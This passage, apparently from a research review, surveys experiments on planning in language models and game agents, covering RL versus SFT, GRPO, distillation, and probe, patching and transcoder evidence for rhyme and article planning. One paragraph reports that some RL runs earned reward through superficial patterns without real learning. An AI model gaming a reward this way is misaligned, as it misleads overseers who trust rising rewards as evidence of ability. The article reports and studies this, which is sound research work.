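Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method familiar from game-playing programs but rare in language models. It trains the network to estimate the value of each possible action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action after it:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A reward at the goal first raises the value of the step that reaches it, then the value of the step before that, and so on backwards. This is also a form of delayed credit, but it assigns a separate value to each choice instead of one score to the whole path.

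When Q-learning rewarded only complete, valid paths, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs. The value of moving to a node came to depend on the goal but not on where the move started, so a step along a real connection had no higher value than a jump to an unconnected node.

A process reward, which scores individual steps, fixed this. The network got 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for any step between unconnected nodes. Wang and colleagues prove that the score of a next node k then approaches

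A + R − 1

where A is 1 if the current node connects to k, and R is 1 if k leads to the goal; otherwise each is 0. Every valid next node ends up with a score of 1, so the network has no reason to drop any of them. In the experiments, this version did about as well as the policy gradient on training pairs and significantly better on new ones.

The penalty identifies illegal steps but not which legal steps lead to the goal, so the network has to learn that from the values of later steps. It did so about equally well whether the current network or the unchanged starting network generated the paths. In this small task, then, the network could learn from the values of later steps without training on its own current mistakes. The comparison doesn't apply directly to training with an outcome reward, because a process reward requires a checker with access to every connection in the graph.

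Wang and colleagues present an experiment on Blocksworld, a standard planning test, as confirmation in a more realistic setting. The task is to rearrange blocks into a target arrangement, one move at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, which they treated as nodes in a graph, connected by legal moves. After SFT on 50,000 paths, the network had failed to learn some rarer moves. Policy gradient training improved its knowledge of the moves, and Q-learning recovered nearly all of them. But the training data included every pair of arrangements, and Wang and colleagues measured the moves stored in the weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can plan for a new pair. It also replaces the blocks with node labels, which makes it closer to a second graph test than a test in language.

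### Recipes and written plans

In these experiments, SFT was the network's only preparation. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, controlled a fuller sequence of pre-training and post-training. They trained language models from scratch on an invented crafting game, in which a player combines materials into new items until it has made a target item. A Star Elixir, for example, requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. A Ruby Matrix requires Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, which the player has to make from simpler materials. The inventory also includes unneeded materials, and the prompt doesn't contain the recipes.

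Before each action, a model wrote a plan in which it stated its goal, recalled the recipe, noted which ingredients were missing, and worked down to something it could make at once. Men and colleagues compared these models with others that had learned to name the next action directly. Written planning raised the success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on tasks that needed one to five actions. The gain was 39.3 percentage points on tasks that needed six to eight actions and 45.8 points on those that needed nine or more.

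Practice on short tasks did not prepare a model for long ones. Men and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at every test task and counted how many tasks it solved at least once. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93.12% of short tasks, 0.83% of middle-length tasks and none of the long ones. It could carry out single steps but could not combine them into a longer plan.

Men and colleagues emphasize in their abstract that a small amount of long-horizon data substantially improves planning. After adding 5% of the long examples to the short and middle-length data, the model solved 11.46% of long tasks. They compare this with a model trained only on short tasks, which solved 0%. The fairer comparison is with the model trained on all the short and middle-length data, which solved 2.71%. Adding half of the long examples raised the figure to 78.54%, and adding the rest brought no further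 gain.

The 5% of long examples made a difference, but most of the ability came with much more data. The size of the effect is uncertain because the model trained with these examples averaged 41.59% success on middle-length tasks, compared with 87.66% for the model trained without long examples. Both had all the middle-length data, and it isn't obvious why a few long examples would do that much harm.

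### Where GRPO helps and where it fails

Men and colleagues started post-training from three models. One had seen only good written plans in pre-training, in four templates. The other two had also seen examples that skipped the planning and just picked materials, often the wrong ones. These examples came in four templates for one model and eight for the other.

Each model then trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 for the finished task, or with on-policy distillation from a teacher model. Men and colleagues ran each method separately on short, middle-length and long tasks. The table gives average success in per cent over all three lengths of test task:

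| Templates in pre-training | Before | GRPO on short | GRPO on middle | GRPO on long | Distillation on short | Distillation on middle | Distillation on long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 planning | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| 4 planning, 4 guessing | 26.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| 4 planning, 8 guessing | 15.2 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 33.8 |

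GRPO clearly helped the model that had learned equal numbers of planning and guessing templates. It could already write good plans, and the reward made it do so more often. The model that had learned only to plan gained nothing, although it still had room to improve, succeeding at only 59.69% of long tasks after GRPO on middle-length ones. Men and colleagues argue that recipes are too specific to each task for reinforcement learning, with its small updates, to teach effectively. They argue that reinforcement learning is better at choosing between general approaches that a model already has.

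GRPO helped the model with the most guessing only when it trained on short tasks. Before post-training, this model had failed every test attempt at a long task, so GRPO had little to reinforce on such tasks and the parameters hardly moved at first. The reward for planning was highest on long tasks, where the model couldn't learn from it, much as in the path-star task.

Distillation still worked for this model, because the teacher evaluates each token whether or not the model finishes the task. Men and colleagues also compared the direction of the parameter updates during training with the direction at the end. Under GRPO, the two agreed less as tasks got longer, while under distillation they stayed fairly close. This fits their explanation that a single score for a long attempt rewards and penalizes many of the wrong steps.

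GRPO did better than distillation on one measure, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts. For the model with equal numbers of templates, training on middle-length tasks with GRPO raised this share from 44.0% to 55.3%. Distillation raised it only to 46.7%, even though distillation led to higher average success. Distillation seems to have made the student follow the teacher's way of planning more reliably, but with less variety.

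The distillation results also depend on a suitable teacher. Men and colleagues trained a second teacher on different recipes for the same items, and it too succeeded at every task. When it taught a student trained on the original recipes, the share of tasks the student solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 44.0% to 36.6%. On middle-length tasks in the area of the game used for training, the student solved 7.5%, compared with 51.25% for a student whose teacher was trained on the same recipes. The teacher penalized correct steps because they differed from the route it would have taken. An outcome reward would avoid this problem because it accepts any route that works.

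Training on their own attempts didn't make these students good at recovering from mistakes either. Men and colleagues found that very few successful attempts contained a wrong step. They recommend adding training examples that start from an error and show how to correct it.

### Rare examples and longer answers

In the crafting game, GRPO mainly made a model use its good templates more often. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how this kind of selection happens. In its main task, parity, the model gets a list of 1s and −1s and has to give their product. Some training examples contain only the answer, while others list the running product after each number, which makes every step easy.

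Each list had 50 numbers, and a quarter of the examples included running products. After teacher forcing on about ten million examples, the model's accuracy was at chance when it always chose the most probable next token. After a switch to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% within a small number of further examples, and the answers grew from one number to 50.

The model had learned the long method during pre-training. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled answers according to the model's own probabilities, it wrote out the running products about a quarter of the time and got those answers right, and otherwise it guessed. Of 200 answers, 50 would be long and correct, 75 short and correct by luck, and 75 short and wrong. If training keeps only the 125 correct answers, the share of long ones rises from 25% to 40%.

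A long answer starts with the first number on the list, because that is the first running product, and a short guess matches it half the time. After writing that number, the model has to continue or stop. If p is the share of long answers, continuing has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so the model's most probable answer switches from short to long once p exceeds 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues observed about the same threshold in trained transformers.

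Each round of this selection doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from 1% long answers, the model would pass the threshold after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the result for a simplified model made of linear predictors, with a reward that checks the running products as well as the final answer. Their transformers behaved similarly when the reward checked only the final answer, although one algorithm became unstable.

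However, reinforcement learning could only strengthen behavior the model already produced. When Tsilivis and colleagues started it too early, answers could get longer without becoming correct. They also trained models to multiply numbers, with the working shown in some examples. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of examples, the model never learned to write out the working during pre-training, and reinforcement learning failed too. With five-digit numbers and working in a quarter of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from almost zero to 100%.

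A similar pattern appeared in a real language model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. SFT levelled off below the accuracy the model reached when every example had a worked solution. GRPO then quickly closed that gap, and the model's answers grew longer. The model kept improving after that, and its solutions stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples, which Tsilivis and colleagues attribute to its pre-training data.

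Running products aren't a plan, because each depends only on the previous product and the next number. But the same selection would favour written plans if they led to success more often. The parity result is therefore some evidence against the conjecture about latent planning. Training on the reward led the model to work out the product in text instead of trying to answer at once. It did not lead the model to compute the product in its activations.

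### How early reinforcement learning can begin

If reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already do, it should fail when applied early in pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested when it starts to work. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy on mathematics problems with GRPO, SFT, or SFT followed by GRPO.

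After only four billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From ten billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone did as well as SFT followed by GRPO and better than SFT alone, even though the model trained with GRPO alone had never trained on the worked solutions.

The earliest successes were unreliable. Between four and ten billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. A companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), says they picked the best of four runs that differed only in random seed. Good and bad runs could earn almost identical rewards during training but perform very differently on new problems, apparently because the model sometimes learned to earn the reward through superficial patterns. A rising reward would therefore be poor evidence that a model has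 learned to plan.

On the harder MATH benchmark, GRPO improved every copy but didn't catch up with SFT. Bansal and colleagues then tried a model with four billion parameters, which started from a higher level but gained no more from GRPO. Adding another ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pre-training helped much more, and GRPO then matched SFT. This agrees with the crafting and parity experiments, in which the earlier data determined how much reinforcement learning could add.

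Bansal and colleagues disagree with the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. When they applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, it solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts. When SFT came first, GRPO slightly reduced that number. They suggest that a model explores less after training on worked solutions to the same problems. These results are a useful check on the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues observed after their SFT stage, though they don't measure how many different solutions the model finds to each problem.

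Another comparison supports Wang and colleagues' emphasis on new data. SFT normally used one worked solution per problem, but when Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT overtook GRPO in the number of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. A model that generates its own solutions also sees many for each problem, which may explain some of its advantage over SFT on a single solution. GRPO also left the model's scores on other subjects almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

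### Plans inside game-playing networks

All the language models in these experiments could write out their reasoning, so we can learn little about latent planning from their success. A network that plays a game by choosing moves cannot write out its reasoning, so if it plans, it must do so in its activations, where researchers can look for the plan and try to change it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and the pressure to look ahead should be strong.

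The agent is model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a program for predicting the effects of its moves. It uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, a recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before every move. Guez and colleagues, and later Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, found that such agents play better with extra computation. That suggests planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that a complicated set of learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

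"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" counts an agent as planning if it forms a sequence of possible future actions, evaluates that sequence by predicting its consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The agent in the study was trained on 250 million moves of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Linear probes were then trained on the agent's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

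The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the agent's activations contained information about its future moves that a simple classifier couldn't get from the position. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also saw the routes change. In one puzzle, the agent started on an obvious route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended a route forwards from a box or backwards from a target, sometimes working on several routes at once.

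Bush and colleagues then changed the representations of these plans to check that the agent uses them. They could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan. This comes close to meeting both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the representation of a later push affected the moves that led up to it. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

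This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce latent planning without examples of good play. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better at this than imitation, because Bush and colleagues did not train the same network to imitate an expert. The agent's design also gave it two advantages that a language model lacks when choosing between *a* and *an*. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and extra rounds of computation let it work out a route before it moves.

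The chess network Leela completes the comparison, though it plays a different game and is a different kind of network. It learns to predict the results of a search program that explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network, used without the search, represents later moves in the line it prefers, and that these representations affect its choice of the present move. The search results already take later moves into account, so training the network to match them rewards foresight at every position, much as a good teacher's judgement does in on-policy distillation. Leela isn't a pure case of imitation, however, because its training positions come from games that earlier versions of the network played against themselves, and its targets improve as the network guiding the search improves.

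## Tests for plans held inside a language model

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a language model has no grid of activations that shows researchers where to look for a plan. For every token, Qwen3-32B computes a hidden state of 5,120 numbers at each of its 64 layers, and researchers don't know in advance which of these numbers, if any, relate to a later word.

Researchers have three main ways to look for plans inside a language model. They can train a probe to predict a later word from earlier hidden states, swap hidden states between two texts to see whether the ending changes, or break the activations into interpretable parts and trace how one part affects another.

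### Reading later words with a probe

A linear probe multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and turns the result into probabilities:

softmax(Wh + b)

Researchers fit the probe's parameters, W and b, to many examples without changing the language model. If the probe then predicts the later word in new examples, the hidden state contains information about that word.

As a check, Ma and Rui first tested probes on ordinary text. The probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. They did far better in the couplets, where the rhyme comes on average eight tokens after the line break. The advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the next word tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it could have been chance in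 models of up to 8 billion parameters but was clearly above zero in the largest ones.

A probe at the line break can predict the likely rhymes even if the model has no plan. The first line ends with the word that sets the rhyme, and attention may simply copy that word's sound to the line break, where the probe can detect it even if the model never uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a hidden state may reveal possible continuations: the model has stored facts about the situation, the model has worked out what would follow from each option, or the probe has learned to reconstruct the answer on its own. Several of these can be true at once, and only the second resembles planning.

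One useful control measures how much a predictor can learn from the text alone. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model picked out the main events and labelled each by what changed: a character's mind, a relationship, or the world around the characters. Probes trained on the hidden state at the end of one event could predict the labels of at least the next four events better than guesses based on the labels' overall frequencies.

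Jung and colleagues then trained equally simple predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes reliably beat these predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. An unresolved quarrel makes a later change in a relationship likely, and an attentive reader could predict that without access to the activations. A better text-based predictor might eliminate the probes' remaining lead.

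To see whether this information affects the output, Jung and colleagues pushed the hidden states of OLMo-3.1-32B in the direction its probe associated with relationship events. A strong push raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, where probes could predict them about as well, strong pushes in either direction reduced the share of relationship events and often ruined the text.

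### Swapping hidden states

Activation patching directly tests whether a hidden state influences the model's output. Researchers save a hidden state while the model runs on one prompt, then run the model on a second prompt and replace its own hidden state with the saved one. If the continuation changes to suit the first prompt, the saved state carries information that the model uses.

Hanna and Ameisen used this method to check a claim about stories. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Zhichen Dong and colleagues reported that probes could predict properties of a whole reply, including its length and the choice of a character in a story, from the model's activations on the prompt. They took this as evidence that the model had planned the reply.

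Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong's group had also used, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at every layer but the first, close to that group's original result.

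Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and copied in the last token's hidden states from that other prompt at every layer. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. In most cases the animal didn't change.

The sentences also gave little sign of planning. One mentioned "a small, curious fox", but *small* and *curious* would suit many animals, so the model could have written them before choosing the fox.

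The test doesn't rule out every kind of plan. After the swap, the model could still use the rest of the original prompt to select the animal, and a plan spread over several tokens might have survived. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they would need to change every relevant feature to produce a strong effect. But their result shows that being able to predict the animal from one hidden state is poor evidence that this state determines it.

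Ma and Rui applied the same method to rhymes. In one of their pairs, the first line ends in *fright* in one version and *fear* in the other. After a successful swap, the second line of the *fright* version might end in *appear*. They made the swap either at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and counted how many second lines took the other rhyme. The table gives the percentages when they replaced every layer at once:

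| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3, 70B | 75 | 2 |

Ma and Rui swapped one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B and saw the rhyme information move from the last word to the line break. In early layers, a swap at the last word changed the rhyme, but one at the line break did not. Around layer 30 this reversed. The success rate at the line break peaked at 63% at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because they had only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

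Two further checks make the difference between models more credible. Ma and Rui used far more prompts, added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the hidden states, and found the same contrast between models. In Gemma-3-27B, adding it at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. They also found five attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, that move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried between those two positions gave the new rhyme in 57% of cases, nearly as often as replacing the whole hidden state.

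It's less clear that Gemma-3-27B plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The state at the line break may represent a particular word, such as *night*, or only the rhyme sound. Ma and Rui scored only the end of the second line, not whether the words before it led up to the new rhyme, so they tested the forward condition but not the backward one. Their results leave open whether the model normally uses this state as it writes or responds to it only when researchers insert a different one.

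The low rates at the line break don't prove that the other models have no plan. They could hold a plan at the last word of the first line, where swaps do change the rhyme. But a swap there also changes the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, so the result can't show whether the model planned the rhyme or just looked that word up later.

### Breaking activations into features

Patching shows that a hidden state matters but not what in it matters. To find out, researchers can use a transcoder. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons that processes one token at a time, and a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to reproduce the block's output in two steps:

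z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the block's input and f is a simple function that can set values to zero. Training keeps most entries of z at zero for any given text. The few active entries are features, and ideally each responds to one recognizable thing. Each transcoder that Hanna and Ameisen used has 163,840 features. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

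A feature circuit is a map of how the active features affect one another and the next token in a particular text. Researchers draw one by holding the model's attention patterns fixed, which lets them calculate each feature's direct effect exactly. They test the map by switching features off or turning them up in the model itself. A successful test is evidence of both what the model represents and where in the model it is represented.

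A transcoder can miss a feature that the model uses, so failing to find a plan in a circuit isn't good evidence that the model has none. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a circuit also leaves out how the model determines which earlier tokens to attend to. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

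### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, with a transcoder of 30 million features. They gave it the first line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of *grab it* had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to choose *rabbit* when it reached the end of the second line.

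The *rabbit* features also helped determine the words in between. In the circuit for the word *like*, they strengthened features that are usually active just before a comparison. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote a transition that suited *habit* instead.

They also suppressed the features for *rabbit* and *habit* and added one for *green*, at one token position at a time. This affected the final word only at the line break.

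In a wider test, researchers added a feature for *rabbit* or *green* in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem's first line was about the moon's gentle light, and the model originally ended the next line with *night*. With the *green* feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the *rabbit* feature it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Both new lines lead up to the new word rather than just adding it at the end.

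The rhyming experiments are the clearest evidence of both forward and backward planning in a language model. They don't show how regularly the model plans, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. The 70% figure measures only how the line ended, while the evidence about the words in between comes from closer study of fewer examples. The experiments also used the finished commercial model, so they don't show which stage of training produced the planning.

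In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried similar interventions on four open base models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a feature at the line break and let the model write the next line, the added word usually came straight away. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, it was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. The intervention was strong, but its effect didn't last until the rhyme. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the added word but still ends on the poem's original rhyme six words later.

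Jacopin had chosen features by the words they make more likely, which favours features that affect the next token. So he also ran a test without a transcoder, in which he took poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and swapped their whole hidden states at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 new lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the swap, and chance could explain the difference. He doesn't think this refutes the Haiku result, since Haiku is probably far larger and his models may be too small to plan rhymes this way.

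He also found that, with the same procedure, the effect of adding a feature varied by a factor of more than a million, depending more on the transcoder than on the model. In a matched comparison, the effect was stronger in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-1.7B. A trend across model sizes may therefore partly reflect how well each transcoder was trained.

### Choosing an article or a verb

Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen-3 is less exposed to this problem, because they began with behaviour, which they could measure without a transcoder. They gave post-trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one. The table gives one example from each task, and the recall of its less common form, meaning the share of cases needing *an*, *is* or *la* in which the model chose it:

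| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | *Someone who handles financial records is* | *an accountant* | Above 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters |
| is/are | *There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there* | *is 1* | Perfect from 8 billion |
| el/la | *El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es* | *el pulpo* | Never above 0.6 |

Recall on the common form, *a*, is a poor test of planning because a model that always writes *a* gets perfect recall. The two smallest models did this on the article task.

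On the verb task, the small models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result early enough to choose the correct verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the models still gave the correct number, producing phrases like *there are 1 dog*.

In Qwen-3-14B, the circuit for the accountant sentence contains features for *accountant* that are active at the word *is*. These features activate others that make *an* more likely. Hanna and Ameisen collected such planning features automatically by selecting those that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded mainly to texts containing it.

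Switching these features off in sentences where a model had chosen the right article lowered the probability of *an*. In sentences where a model had chosen the wrong article, turning the features up to five times their usual strength raised the probability of *an* sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features brought no such improvement. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed *a*, probably because a model can get those right just from how common *a* is.

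Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for *accountant* might promote *an* merely because the two words often appear together. They changed the planning features but held all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through separate features for the article. They also considered whether the model treats *an accountant* as a single long word, but this explanation hardly fits *is 1*.

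Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article without it. Hanna and Ameisen counted far fewer active planning features in these models when they got *an* wrong than when they got it right. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. The middle-sized models seem to have the necessary connections but often fail to activate the representation of the noun.

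The method worked less well in Spanish, where Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features on the *el/la* task, and changing them made little difference. They had more success with ten Chinese sentences in which a noun determines the measure word before it, much as "bread" determines "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When they replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, the measure word changed to match in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

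These experiments meet both conditions of their definition, at least in English, but each plan extends only one word past the word it has to influence.

### Rhymes without preparation

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each Qwen-3 model write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed perfectly about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel sound about 80% of the time.

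The circuits suggest that the model usually rhymes without much planning. After it has written most of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active. These direct its attention to the end of the first line, and the rhyme sound it retrieves from there helps determine the last word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the rhyme features at the end of the first line act as a plan. They suppressed those features and strengthened features taken from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the forward condition. That is a fair rate, since they rhymed only about 60% of the time without the intervention.

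For the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing under the intervention, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line. Instead, it produced the rhyme about equally often from either line.

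In the larger models, the words in the middle of the line changed more than random variation would explain, but they didn't lead to the new rhyme any better. Some of these lines might still count as planned under Nainani and colleagues' looser criterion, which doesn't require the words in between to suit the goal. Maar and colleagues, using a different steering method and measure, report both forward and backward planning across 23 open models.

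A few of Qwen-3-14B's circuits showed signs of planning for short phrases. In these circuits, a feature for *night* became active before the model wrote *in the night*. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while models continued fragments of children's stories, which didn't need to rhyme. A sentence about a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it became one about a girl who saw a cat in the night.

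A steering attempt counted as a success only if the steered word appeared, the text stayed coherent, and the words before it changed to suit it. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three requirements in only about 10% of cases. The result also depended on how strongly the features were turned up, and a person had to judge whether the earlier words really suited the target. Some of these phrases might come from common word sequences instead of planning, since *in the* often comes before *night*.

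This 10% and the 70% for Claude 3.5 Haiku measure different things. Lindsey and colleagues counted lines of verse that ended in the added word, whereas Hanna and Ameisen used prose and also required coherence and suitable preparation. Haiku does seem to plan further ahead, since its *rabbit* features shaped a whole line and the Qwen-3 couplets showed little backward planning, but we can't tell from these figures how much further.

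### Holding size and family fixed

A researcher could easily mistake a difference between models for an effect of training. Qwen-3 can't choose *an* at 1.7 billion parameters but does so reliably at 14 billion. At the line break, Gemma-3 shows no effect with 12 billion parameters and a large one with 27 billion. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the larger Llama-3.1-70B shows almost no effect there. Ma and Rui don't know what sets Gemma-3-27B apart, but suggest it could be the architecture or the training.

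If a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning shows more planning than an unrelated model trained without it, the difference could easily come from size, family or both. A fair test would start from one model, train copies in different ways, and give every copy the same planning task. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version at least holds size and family fixed.

The comparison would also need a model of the right size. Two copies of Qwen-3-0.6B might both write *a* every time, and the comparison would then miss any training effect too small to change that output. A difference could show up more easily on the article task at 4 or 8 billion parameters, where planning features exist but often stay inactive.

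A transcoder fitted to one copy of the model may reproduce the other less accurately, so a plan could seem to disappear only because the transcoder fits poorly. Patching avoids this problem because it uses only hidden states the model itself produced, but it reveals less about what those states represent.

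## Language models before and after post-training

The most direct test available in real models is to compare the same model before and after post-training. Maar and colleagues did this with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Twenty-two of them form eleven pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, and the other is the post-trained Qwen3-32B, whose base version isn't public. The post-trained models generally scored higher on measures of planning, but the base models planned too.

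### Steering a couplet towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues worked with ten rhyme families, sets of words that rhyme with one another, such as *king* and *ring*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each family, and used 85 of them to build steering vectors and 20 for testing. Each prompt consisted of the words "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, and the model wrote the second line. To push the model from one rhyme to another, they calculated

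s = 1.5 × (h₂ − h₁)

where h₁ is the average hidden state at a particular token over lines with the original rhyme, and h₂ is the same average over lines with the new one. They added s in one layer and at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Any effect on the second line therefore had to start from that token.

One of the first lines ended in *reddish brick*, and the post-trained Gemma 2 9B continued it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with *rain*, the model tended to write "enduring sun and rain" instead. The new last word, *rain*, meets the forward condition, and *sun and* looks like preparation for that word.

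To measure such preparation, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the same model complete what was left. The remaining text, *And stood for years, enduring sun and*, does not show which sound the line should end on. If the model still completes it with *rain*, the words before it must make that ending likely. The chance level was how often the completions fell into one of the other rhyme families.

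Every model, including the base models, beat chance on this regeneration test. Lines a model wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as its ordinary lines led to the original one. Post-trained models rhymed more often than their base versions and tended to score higher on the planning measures, such as the share of positions in the second line where steering changed the most probable next token.

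The regeneration test may not distinguish planning from staying on the subject, in either version of a model. Many lines that end in *-ight* are probably about night or light, so a steering vector built from them may encode the subject as well as the sound. A second line that stays on that subject would be likely to end in *night* even if the model hadn't planned the ending. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing training lines when too many ended in the same word, but probably didn't remove it.

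Steering towards a single word worked less well than steering towards a rhyme. Trying to make the second line end in *night* rather than *light*, or the reverse, changed the probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The plans found in these models seem to concern the sound of the ending more than a particular word.

### What the base models already do

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked in both the base and post-trained versions.

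This narrows Ma and Rui's open question of whether architecture or training sets Gemma-3-27B apart. If the base model also shows the effect, post-training can't have created it, so the cause must be the architecture, pre-training, or both. Teacher forcing was apparently enough to produce one of the clearest signs of rhyme planning in any open model.

Maar and colleagues also traced how the plan reaches later words in the post-trained Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads read from the last word of the first line and from the line break. Giving these two heads their outputs from a steered run, while leaving the rest of the model unsteered, recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four example couplets. The same experiment on the base version would show whether post-training strengthened these heads or brought in new ones.

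In a second task, Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as *elephant* and *whale*, and steered models from one noun to the other at or near the end of a question. In all 23 models, this shifted both the noun and the choice between *a* and *an*. The base models therefore showed some backward planning on the kind of choice that Hanna and Ameisen use to illustrate their conjecture.

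### Better rhyming or more planning

A model that rhymes more often will tend to get a higher regeneration score, even if it plans no better. Maar and colleagues calculate the score over all of a model's couplets, including those that don't rhyme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line leads back to the right rhyme family 50% of the time if the couplet rhymed and 5% of the time if it didn't. A base model that rhymes in 40% of its couplets would score

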